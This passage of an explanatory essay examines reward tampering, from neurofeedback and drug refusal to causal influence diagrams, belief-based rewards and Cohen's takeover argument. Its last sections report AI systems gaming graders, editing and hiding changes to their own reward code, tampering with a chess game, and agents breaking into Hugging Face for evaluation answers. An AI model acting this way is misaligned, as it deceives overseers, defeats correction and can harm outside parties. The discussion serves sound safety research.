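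A later analysis is less encouraging. Hellrung, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, combined two studies in which 59 people tried to raise activity in the dopamine midbrain by imagining rewards. The researchers measured how far this raised activity above its resting level, before and after training. After training, this increase had changed by an average of 0.01 in one group and −0.02 in another, against −0.05 in people given inverted feedback, and the differences weren't significant. But individuals varied a lot, and among people with accurate feedback, those who improved more during training also tended to have more control afterwards (correlation 0.62). Some people may therefore be able to raise this activity at will, but not everyone learns to do so in an hour in a scanner.

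A 2026 trial tested whether such control could affect the body. ScienceBlog's *Can Hope Actually Heal?* describes how Nitzan Lubianiker and colleagues at Tel Aviv University gave volunteers neurofeedback training and then a hepatitis B vaccine. Of the 85 healthy adults in the trial, 34 trained on reward regions, 34 had control neurofeedback and 17 had none, according to the research website The Mental Elf. People with higher VTA activity had more antibodies in their blood over the following weeks, but Scientific American reports no significant difference in antibodies between the group trained on reward regions and the others. The link is therefore a correlation between individuals, and another factor, such as general health or mood, might explain both the VTA activity and the antibodies. Nature Asia (2026) adds that the trial didn't test whether the vaccine protected anyone better.

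### Why can't people live on imagined meals?

Even if thoughts can activate the reward system a little, hungry people still cook dinner instead of just imagining it, possibly because imagination affects the hardwired circuits only weakly. The neurofeedback results support this explanation, since untrained people couldn't reliably raise VTA activity and many trained people couldn't either. But the VTA isn't the hunger circuit, and some thoughts have strong bodily effects, such as when thinking of a lemon makes someone's mouth water or a worry makes their heart race.

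The body could also correct for an imagined meal by measuring whether calories arrive. In mice, the hunger cells soon become active again if no calories follow the sight of food. This must be part of why imagining a meal doesn't end hunger, but it can't be the whole explanation for rewards in general, because no organ measures whether the applause in a daydream was real.

The third possibility is that imagining a meal loses its learned value when no meal follows. In the formula for δ, suppose that a meal brings a reward of 10 and that expecting or vividly imagining it temporarily raises V from 0 to 10.

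| Episode | Error at the start | Error at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the meal, then stopping | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Expecting the meal, then eating it | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 10 |
| Pressing a pedal that adds 10 to the error | 0 + 0 − 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 10 |

Imagining a reward acts through the value function, V, so a later loss cancels the early credit, as when a mouse sees a meal and then loses it. The disappointment also lowers the value of imagining alone. With a learning rate of 0.3, a value of 10 would fall to 7 after one episode without reward and to about 1.7 after five. No later disappointment cancels the electrode's contribution. This difference may be the main reason a rat can spend a day pressing a pedal for stimulation but not a day imagining rewards.

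Foo's mice fit this explanation well, because they stopped raising their dopamine within a day after the sugar stopped. But people return to the same pleasant daydreams for years. An imagined meal may keep its value because people also imagine meals when they plan them, and those thoughts often lead to food. For that value to fade, a person would have to learn that idle imagining differs from planning, and the two can feel much alike.

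The explanations could all be true, and experiments could distinguish their effects. If weak imagination is the limit, people with vivid imagery should feel less hungry after imagining a meal than other people. If hunger depends mostly on the body's measurements, imagining a meal should reduce it only briefly, and by as much on the twentieth attempt as on the first. If the learned value fades, the first few attempts should reduce hunger most.

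### Looking away

Besides trying to raise its reward, a learner could avoid thoughts and sights that would lower it, which takes no special skill. For example, someone who expects bad news can leave a letter unopened. Motivated reasoning is a subtler version, in which a person searches harder for arguments for the conclusion they want to be true, or stops searching once they have found one.

Byrnes applies this to compassion in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. In his theory, an inborn drive makes it unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering, which also gives people a reason not to think about it. He holds that people constantly choose, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that the choice depends substantially on which feels better. As a result, a person can come to treat someone's suffering as if it didn't count.

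In the chain from world to reward, looking away resembles covering the camera, while talking oneself out of what one saw resembles changing the interpretation. Neither changes the inborn drive. If noticing a stranger's distress lowers reward by 5 units and ignoring it does not lower it at all, a learner that treats attention as an action will learn to ignore the distress. Someone who leaves a bill unopened eventually has to face it, because the debt grows and someone comes to collect. Ignoring a stranger's pain may never have bad consequences for the person who does it, so this kind of avoidance could last much longer than imagining a meal.

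This argument is plausible, but it follows from Byrnes's theory and isn't evidence for it. People may walk past a stranger because they're in a hurry, don't know how to help or think that someone else will. A good test would give people the chance to learn about another person's suffering when they could do nothing about it, and vary only how unpleasant the knowledge would be. Worry is a difficulty for the theory, since people often can't stop thinking about things that upset them. Perhaps a hardwired alarm holds attention more firmly on threats to oneself than on other people's troubles. If so, what feels better is only one influence on what people notice.

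### Why do most people decline addictive drugs?

Many people know that cocaine would produce intense pleasure but have no wish to try it. Byrnes thinks this is consistent with the brain learning from reward, because a system trained by reward need not want reward itself. It chooses between plans using its current value function. A person who has never taken cocaine has learned to value friends, work and health, and the plan "become addicted" scores badly by those standards. Taking the drug would change the value function and make the person want more, but the decision about the first dose depends on the present value function, which understanding how the drug works doesn't change.

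Suppose a person predicts that taking a drug would deliver 100 units of reward but also lead them to neglect their children. A planner that adds up forecast reward counts the full 100, while one that evaluates the outcome by its current values considers mainly the neglect and may give the 100 no weight.

Some other writers on AI safety argue that people do pursue reward, but badly. In their view, people judge a plan by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how good each would feel. The vivid thought of hurting their family therefore outweighs many pleasant hours that are harder to picture. A better reasoner, they argue, would add up future reward more accurately and so pursue it more consistently. However, some very capable people knowingly give up comfort or even their lives for something they care about more. Even if clever people were slightly more hedonistic on average,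 that wouldn't mean reward is what people in general are after.

Another objection is that learning within one lifetime can't explain why people care about the real world. If an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a button, a simple agent might enjoy a video of the button. A somewhat smarter one would care about the real button, and a smarter one still might notice the wire behind it and care about that instead. An agent would end up caring about the button only by luck, so perhaps evolution built the attachment to real things into people directly. Byrnes replies that a video brings no reward, so an agent that keeps learning will soon lose interest in it. The agent can also know about the wire and still want the button pressed, and then cutting into the wall would destroy what it values.

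The animal experiments support Byrnes's view on one point. Millard's rats learned from a near-natural dopamine signal without working hard to get more of it, so a signal can train an animal without the animal wanting it. Olds's rats had no urge to press the pedal until they had felt the current, but this is little help in choosing between the two views, since a rat can't foresee what a pedal will do. People can foresee such effects, so the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an "experience machine", which would give someone a simulated life full of rewarding experiences, comes closer to a test. Most people say they would refuse it, which the two sides explain differently. Testing their explanations would require removing the machine's vivid drawbacks, for instance by guaranteeing that nobody left behind would suffer. If people refuse because they are bad at pursuing reward,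 many should then change their minds, whereas on Byrnes's view those who value real friendships and achievements should still refuse.

People probably differ in this. A person can learn the concept "whatever makes me feel good", and because it accompanies many rewards, it may acquire some value of its own. Even on Byrnes's account, the protection lasts only until the first dose. A person can hear what cocaine does to others and never try it, but a learner that tries unfamiliar actions at random may take the first dose before it has any reason to refuse.

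## When does an artificial agent gain by altering its reward inputs?

An agent that plans can work out what tampering would earn before trying it, whereas a learner that tries things at random can only discover tampering by accident. Suppose a cleaning robot has 20 steps and gets 1 point for each step on which its camera shows no dirt. Cleaning the room takes 5 steps and earns 15 points over the remaining steps. Covering the camera takes 1 step and earns 19. A robot that forecasts its reward accurately and chooses actions to maximize it will cover the camera.

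The robot has made no mistake, so making it better at planning wouldn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues therefore looked for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering, however capable it becomes.

### From action to reward, arrow by arrow

The main tool for this analysis is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

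Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to bring something about if it can do so and if this would increase its reward. On a diagram, only things that lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward can meet this condition. The cleaning robot has at least three such paths:

- action → dirt on the floor → picture → reward
- action → cloth on the lens → picture → reward
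- action → reward function → reward

The designers want the robot to use the path through the dirt. Using the path through the cloth is input tampering, and using the path through the reward function is reward function tampering.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave every picture the maximum reward, the robot could still rewrite it but would gain nothing. Some influence is also harmless. If something affects reward only by informing the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A robot might wipe a smudge off the floor plan it navigates by, but it would have no reason to falsify the plan.

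Designers can also check for tampering with the reward function more easily than for tampering with its inputs. The reward function is a program, so designers can run it on any input and see what number it returns. The process that turns a room into a picture takes the whole room as its input, and nobody can test it on every possible room.

### Judging the future by today's rule

The remedy for function tampering is current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite their own code. When the agent imagines a possible future, it scores that future with the reward function it has now, even if the function would be different by then. An ordinary agent maximises the sum over future times t of

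R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. The modified agent replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, the settings at the moment of decision, k. Suppose the robot could rewrite its function to pay 100 points for a dirty floor. The new function would give a dirty floor 100 points, but the present one gives it none, so the rewrite has no appeal. A person who refuses cocaine because of what they value now is reasoning in a similar way.

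However, people sometimes need to correct a reward function. In one version of Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands in the agent's way and corrects the function's settings if the agent walks past, but the agent can also go round the user or change the settings itself. Which of these it does depends on how it plans.

| How the agent scores its plans | What it does |
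|---|---|
| By the rewards it will actually receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collects both |
| By its current function, foreseeing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring the effect of any change on its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |

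An agent that foresees the effect of a correction has a reason to protect its current reward function, even a wrong one. If it instead plans as if it would always keep that function, it has no reason to protect or change it. Designers therefore have to decide whether guarding the function against accidents matters more than being able to correct it.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both designs also assume that the function scores the state of the world, not its own future settings. For an agent that foresees changes, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter them just to learn from the user's reaction.

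### Which agents would use a delusion box?

Current-reward-function optimization doesn't stop the robot from covering its camera. The current reward function assigns the maximum reward to a dark image, so a plan that leads to dark images still scores highly.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme version of this problem. They imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, and considered four idealised agents with different aims and unlimited computing power.

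The reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can set the box to deliver 1 every time. It may not be certain that it has such a box. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

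P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If ordinary work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has one.

Two of the other agents also use the box. A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a goal, and success is worth less the longer it takes. The box can often produce matching observations sooner than the agent could by acting on the world. A prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation, so it sets the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Both agents must replace their observations of the world with false ones, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward alone and still see everything else.

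The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and a signal it wrote itself carries no information about the world outside. It would be poorly suited to cleaning floors, though, because its goal doesn't depend on whether they are clean.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments, not proofs, and no real agent has unlimited computing power. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt an observation if it also uses that observation to choose its actions. A robot that needs its camera to act therefore has less reason to tamper with it, unless its reward function uses a separate camera.

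### Paying for beliefs instead of pictures

One way to counter input tampering is to base rewards on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The robot's history includes the dirt it saw earlier and the movement that put the cloth over the lens, so the reward function can give no reward for the darkness that follows. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function could reward only following that policy exactly. In their grid world, it would reward an agent that moves up once, moves right once and stops. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful function has to reward finished work in histories the designer did not plan, which is much harder to achieve.

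In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed belief-based reward as an alternative, in which reward depends on the agent's estimate of the world. The agent still uses observations to keep that estimate accurate, but a favourable observation no longer brings reward by itself.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward at each step is the probability, according to its world model, that the room is clean. The room starts out dirty, with a probability of 0.1. The robot knows that a cloth on the lens doesn't clean the floor, so the probability stays at 0.1 after it covers the camera. After cleaning, it is sure that the room is clean. Counting only the steps after either job is finished, the totals are:

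| Plan | Steps left | Total if the picture earns the reward | Total if the belief earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Cover the camera | 19 | 19 × 1 = 19 | 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 |

Cleaning is now clearly the better plan, and it would still be better if the beliefs were somewhat inaccurate. Covering the lens becomes better only if the robot afterwards assigns a probability above 15/19, or about 0.79, to the room being clean. A robot that took darkness as good evidence of a clean room, and put that probability at 0.8, would earn 15.2 by covering the lens.

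The agent's model of the world must therefore be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends rewards based on such a model but gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. The same limitation applies to placebos. Basing reward on the agent's beliefs removes the gain from a deception only if the agent can see through it, and a patient who uses a dummy cream believes in the cream.

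The robot must also judge its plans with its current world model. Otherwise, a plan to damage that model until it represented the room as clean would look as good as cleaning the room. For the same reason, training must not adjust the robot's beliefs to increase its reward, though this is difficult to ensure in practice.

Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. A world model might encode 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function built for the old format would then reward the agent for a dirty room. An agent that foresaw this might resist improvements to its world model, just as the rock-collecting agent avoided the user. The agent loses this incentive too if it ignores such changes when planning.

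Finally, the beliefs must represent the thing that matters. A world model trained to predict observations need not track dirt that will never affect any observation. In Everitt and colleagues' grid world, an agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, but adding a fifth picture clears them all and reveals the real scene. To predict that scene well, the model has to track where the real diamonds are, and the reward function can use that information. If the agent could never clear its view, the model might lose track of the diamonds.

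### Steering a reward that is still being learned

The remedies so far mostly depend on the agent already having the right reward function, or on someone correcting it. Some systems have to learn their reward function from people while already acting on what they have learned. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, who studied such systems in 2020, call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to learn.

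Suppose a robot will clean both the kitchen and the hall, but either Ana or Ben will decide which room counts towards its score. Ana is nearby and always chooses the kitchen, while Ben is upstairs and always chooses the hall. Walking up to Ben takes time away from cleaning, so both rooms end up slightly dirtier.

| Policy | Kitchen score | Hall score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ana | 6 | 9 | 6 |
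| Ask Ben | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The robot asks Ben, although this gives a worse result in both rooms. Armstrong and colleagues showed that riggable learning can lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse by every reward function it is considering.

Now suppose that the household tossed a coin that morning to choose the room, and Ana and Ben report the result honestly. The expected reward function is half kitchen and half hall whichever of them the robot asks, so the process is no longer riggable. Asking Ana is worth 7.5 on average and asking Ben 6.5, so the robot asks Ana and avoids the walk. The process also meets a stronger condition that Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceability, because the robot is learning a fact that its actions can't change.

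Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. An agent can treat what the user wants as a hidden fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. Or it can work out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going straight to the user and waiting, and then pursue that function.

Neither approach stops the agent from seeking more information. This is usually helpful, but it could include interrogating the user. Treating the user's wishes as a hidden fact also requires designers to specify how those wishes relate to the user's behaviour, because the agent never observes the wishes directly. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

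### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents will probably tamper with their reward unless their designers take special care. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box is always correct, so the thought experiment sets aside the problem of specifying the right goal.

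Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen in training. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera records. To find out which is right, the agent could hold paper with a different number in front of the lens. It would then discover that the reward follows the camera. The argument that an advanced agent would run this test and then take control has six premises.

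| Premise | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that don't require such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An agent designed to expect the worst from untried actions |
| It doesn't consider the camera hypothesis far less plausible than the box hypothesis | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is much the simpler idea |
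| Testing the hypotheses costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its range of actions is wide enough to let it take lasting control of its reward | An agent that can only show text to a person sealed in a room with it |
| It can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen offers no exception |

The first premise now has some mathematical support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model must be more accurate for the agent to perform better or handle more complex goals. The proof doesn't show that the model includes the machinery behind the agent's reward, although an agent that works with computers and cameras would have reason to understand them.

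The next three premises depend on one another. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and a test uses up 10 steps without any reward. If the agent has T steps ahead of it and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of q, testing pays when

(T − 10)(0.6 + 0.4q) > 0.6T

If q is 0.5, an agent gains by testing when it has more than 40 steps ahead of it. If q is 0.01, it needs more than 1,510 steps, and if q is one in a billion, it needs about 15 billion. An agent that plans far ahead may therefore test even an idea it considers unlikely.

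Designers may not be able to teach the agent that the camera hypothesis is wrong by putting paper in front of the lens during training and pressing a button meaning "ignore this reward". The agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks it may be worth investigating whether many such complications could make the camera hypothesis too elaborate to be plausible.

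The final step, from tampering to catastrophe, needs the strongest assumptions. An agent that only covered its camera would lose its reward when people noticed and switched it off. Cohen reasons that a long-term planner would therefore tamper only as part of a plan that prevented people from interfering. It would also never have enough security, because it would build more defences even if they only raised the chance of perfect reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. Whether any available plan could achieve this depends on the agent's abilities and the world's defences, and the magic box example covers neither.

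Cohen suggests several ways to avoid this problem, including agents that care only about the reward they will get in roughly the next hour. This could rule out plans for taking over the world, but not quick tampering. With three steps left, the cleaning robot still earns 2 points by covering its camera and none by starting to clean.

### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

The podcast's hosts also put to Cohen an objection from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who thinks this reasoning misunderstands what reward does. On Turner's view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it but doesn't automatically become something the agent wants. Suppose people reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and it later learns that a button delivers reward. It will judge the button by the aims it already has from training, much as people judge cocaine on Byrnes's account.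 Pressing the button would train it to leave rubbish on the floor, so the robot has a reason not to press it.

Training favours robots that collect a lot of reward. If reward comes only when rubbish reaches the bin, training favours robots that aim to bin rubbish as strongly as robots that aim to get reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making this their main aim in life.

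Turner has since acknowledged a gap in the original argument, which relied on agents developing other aims before they knew anything about reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

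In Hear This Idea, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game it must find out what counts as success, and the score is its evidence. Any such agent must treat some observation as information about its goal, and it can interfere with the equipment that delivers that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. He considers evolution a slow and crude form of training because it can't prepare people for sperm banks until they exist, whereas a training algorithm with a good world model can test an agent on situations that haven't happened yet.

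The video game example shows that an advanced agent needs evidence about its goal, but the agent doesn't have to pursue that evidence as its goal. A student can use marks to find out what a teacher wants without wishing to forge them. In slides on reinforcement learning, de Font Reaulx makes a related distinction. In the standard picture, reward both teaches the agent and is what it pursues. In the alternative, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable, and rewards are only observations of it. An agent of that kind would have no reason to forge its rewards, because doing so would not change the hidden quantity.

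Part of the disagreement is about which kind of agent people will build. Cohen's argument applies directly to a program that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and Turner accepts that an idealised agent of this type would seize control of its reward. Turner's argument is mainly about systems whose behaviour is shaped by training, without any such search. Richens and colleagues' result suggests that these systems will also have world models if they are capable enough. They may therefore be able to foresee what tampering would achieve, though a world model doesn't determine which outcomes an agent will pursue.

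An experiment could separate the two views by making an agent choose between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task, as some experiments with language models have begun to do. The agent would need to understand how its reward works, and nobody should have told it to maximise reward. It would also need to believe that it could keep the reward, since Cohen expects a capable agent to behave well whenever tampering would get it switched off. Its first opportunity to tamper would be the most informative, because learning to tamper only after doing so by accident and being rewarded would fit both views.

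A comment on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a later post by Turner, suggests asking which point on the causal chain an agent's plans aim at. Researchers could test this by breaking one link at a time. If a robot pursues clean floors, it should still clean when it knows that the camera is disconnected and no reward will follow. If it pursues clean-looking pictures, it should cover the lens even when nothing records the score. If it pursues the score itself, it should leave both the floor and the lens alone when it can overwrite the score directly.

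## What have AI systems done when they could influence their reward?

Most of the evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. After learning to predict text, they go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their output. The grader can be a reward model, a set of automatic tests for a program, or a second language model given written instructions. It serves as the reward function in the chain from world to reward.

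Researchers and journalists use "reward hacking" for almost any high score that doesn't reflect good work. The term covers gaming, where a model finds answers that the grader misjudges, and tampering, where it changes what the grader receives or computes. Many results also come from testing models after training, when they receive no reward and don't learn. These tests can reveal behavior learned in training, but they can't show what a model would learn if tampering increased its reward.

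### Scores that rise while quality falls

A reward model's scores match people's judgments of most ordinary answers, so training an AI system to raise those scores usually improves its answers at first. With more training, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimization.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model's answers are optimized against an imperfect reward model. People can't rate every answer that a model produces in training, so the team used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its ratings to train a second reward model, the proxy, and then optimized answers against the proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose like √K and then declined, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the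 model's behaviour has moved from where it started.

The simplest kind of optimization is to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, Gao's team fitted the formula

true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √K

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors catch up. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| K | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
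| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell that K = 4 was the best place to stop. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and searching harder for high scores turns up more of the overrated answers.

Newer training methods haven't removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among finished answers. The decline can begin during the first pass through the training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds that when a model repeatedly revises its work for an evaluator model, the evaluator's scores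 can keep rising as the work gets worse. Developers also can't yet calculate a safe stopping point from the amount of preference data they have. Gao's team found no clean rule for this, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still treats accurate laws as a goal.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a world model, a language model trained to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, with a judge model scoring the predictions. According to the paper, a model trained this way can learn to insert phrases praising its own prediction, which raise the score without making the prediction more accurate. The Qwen team's remedies included basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise can't influence, and giving no credit for praise where the correct output is fully determined.

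In all these cases the grader works as built, so this is reward-model exploitation, not tampering. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits known biases of reward models and hides this. They trained it to do so to let others practise detection, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this result.

### A bucket over the sensor

The closest counterpart to the robot with the covered camera is a small grid world called Tomato Watering. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, which keep drying out, and it earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. While the agent stands on one particular square, it has a bucket over its head and every tomato looks watered. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

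In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao turned this and eight other grid worlds into text and tested four language models on them without any further training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The models saw the grid and the available actions, but the prompt didn't explain the goal or what earned reward.

| Model | Average observed reward | Average hidden score |
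|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three models received more reward than their watering justified, which is consistent with using the bucket. The fourth model's reward matched its watering exactly. An agent maximizing reward would have stayed on the bucket and collected about 55, and no model came near that. Nobody had told the models what the reward was for, so they may have moved onto the bucket square by chance. The averages also don't show how many episodes included excess reward.

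Four of the other grid worlds also had a hidden score that could differ from the observed reward. In one, Boat Race, an agent is supposed to complete laps but is rewarded for crossing arrows on the track. GPT-5-mini exploited this by moving back and forth over a single arrow. Unclear instructions explain some failures of this kind. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45. Good scores could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, but only because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect.

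Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. This widened the gap between observed and hidden scores. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, but they stopped exploring before they found the safer one. These runs show that reward training can entrench gaming. They used four of the grid worlds but not Tomato Watering, so we don't know whether the same training would teach a language model to stay on the bucket.

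### Models that mark their own work

Some training methods ask a model to evaluate itself, since human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested what happens when the evaluation sets the reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in a sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

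- In the control condition, an external score set the reward and the model gave no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded its answer, but the external score still set the reward.
- In the "self-grade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, it learned to write worse summaries and give them nearly full marks. The reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1, while the external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

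In the honest condition, where grades had no effect on reward, the models' grades for summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.55. When the grades set the reward, the excess was about 0.92, so the link to reward added roughly 0.37. The external score counted words shared with a reference summary, which penalizes a good summary in different words, so 0.55 probably overstates how overconfident the models were. The 0.37 difference is more reliable because both conditions used the same measure. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the excess was only about 0.20 when grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they didn't.

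A model can also learn a task while tampering with its reward. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. On the chain from world to reward, these models controlled the reward itself. They didn't need a plan to do so, because the experimenters had asked for a grade and training made high grades more common by rewarding them. Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate it. They add that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it understood that people use them to decide which models to deploy.

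A subtler form of self-marking uses agreement instead of an answer key. The model answers the same question several times, its most common answer counts as correct, and each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer will usually be the most common, and training will make it more common still. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that under this kind of reward, the answer that starts out most likely ends up with a probability of 1, whether or not it is right.

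The same process helps on questions where the right answer starts out in the lead, which may be why accuracy often improves for a while before it collapses. The collapse can go further than the proof suggests, because a model can learn to make its answers agree by giving the same one regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers by a three-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of training on science problems. The model's reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams for a question about dissolving sugar and derived the correct formula for one about a spinning wheel. Its final answer to both was 0, and it received full reward both times.

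*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares self-rewarding methods with training on true answers. Three self-rewarding methods, including one based on agreement among the model's answers and one based on its confidence, collapsed on both sets of mathematics problems, while training on true answers remained stable. The paper proposes rephrasing each question and using the answers to one version to check the answers to the other, which prevented collapse in the experiments. The check is imperfect, because a model that answered 0 to both versions would pass it.

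Byrnes's enzyme circuit also treats its own predictions as correct between overrides, but the arrival or absence of food eventually corrects it. A model trained only on agreement among its own answers never gets such a correction.

### Access to the reward code

An agent that works with files may be able to access the program that calculates its score. In an early experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, from telling users what they wanted to hear to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then let the model see and edit a copy of the code for its own reward. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 runs (0.14%), and in 7 of these it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never altered its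 reward in 100,000 runs.

Training a model on mild gaming can occasionally lead it to tamper with its reward. The count of tampering runs probably overstates how often the model was trying to cheat. The reward file contained little more than a function that always returned −10, and in many of the counted runs the model seems to have treated this as a mistake and fixed it.

Later models behaved this way much more often in a chess test. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against an engine far too strong for them and gave them access to the computer running the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the updated results. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview tried to interfere in 36% of 123 runs. One method was to edit the file that stored the position.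 This falsified the input to the scoring if the file is a record of the game, but if the file is the game itself, the model changed the world in a way that the instruction to win didn't clearly forbid. The models received no reward in the test, so the result is better evidence of a willingness to take shortcuts than of a desire for reward.

Gaming can do more damage than tampering. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Submitting stolen answers doesn't change the grader, so this was gaming by the definitions used here, and it harmed a company outside the test.

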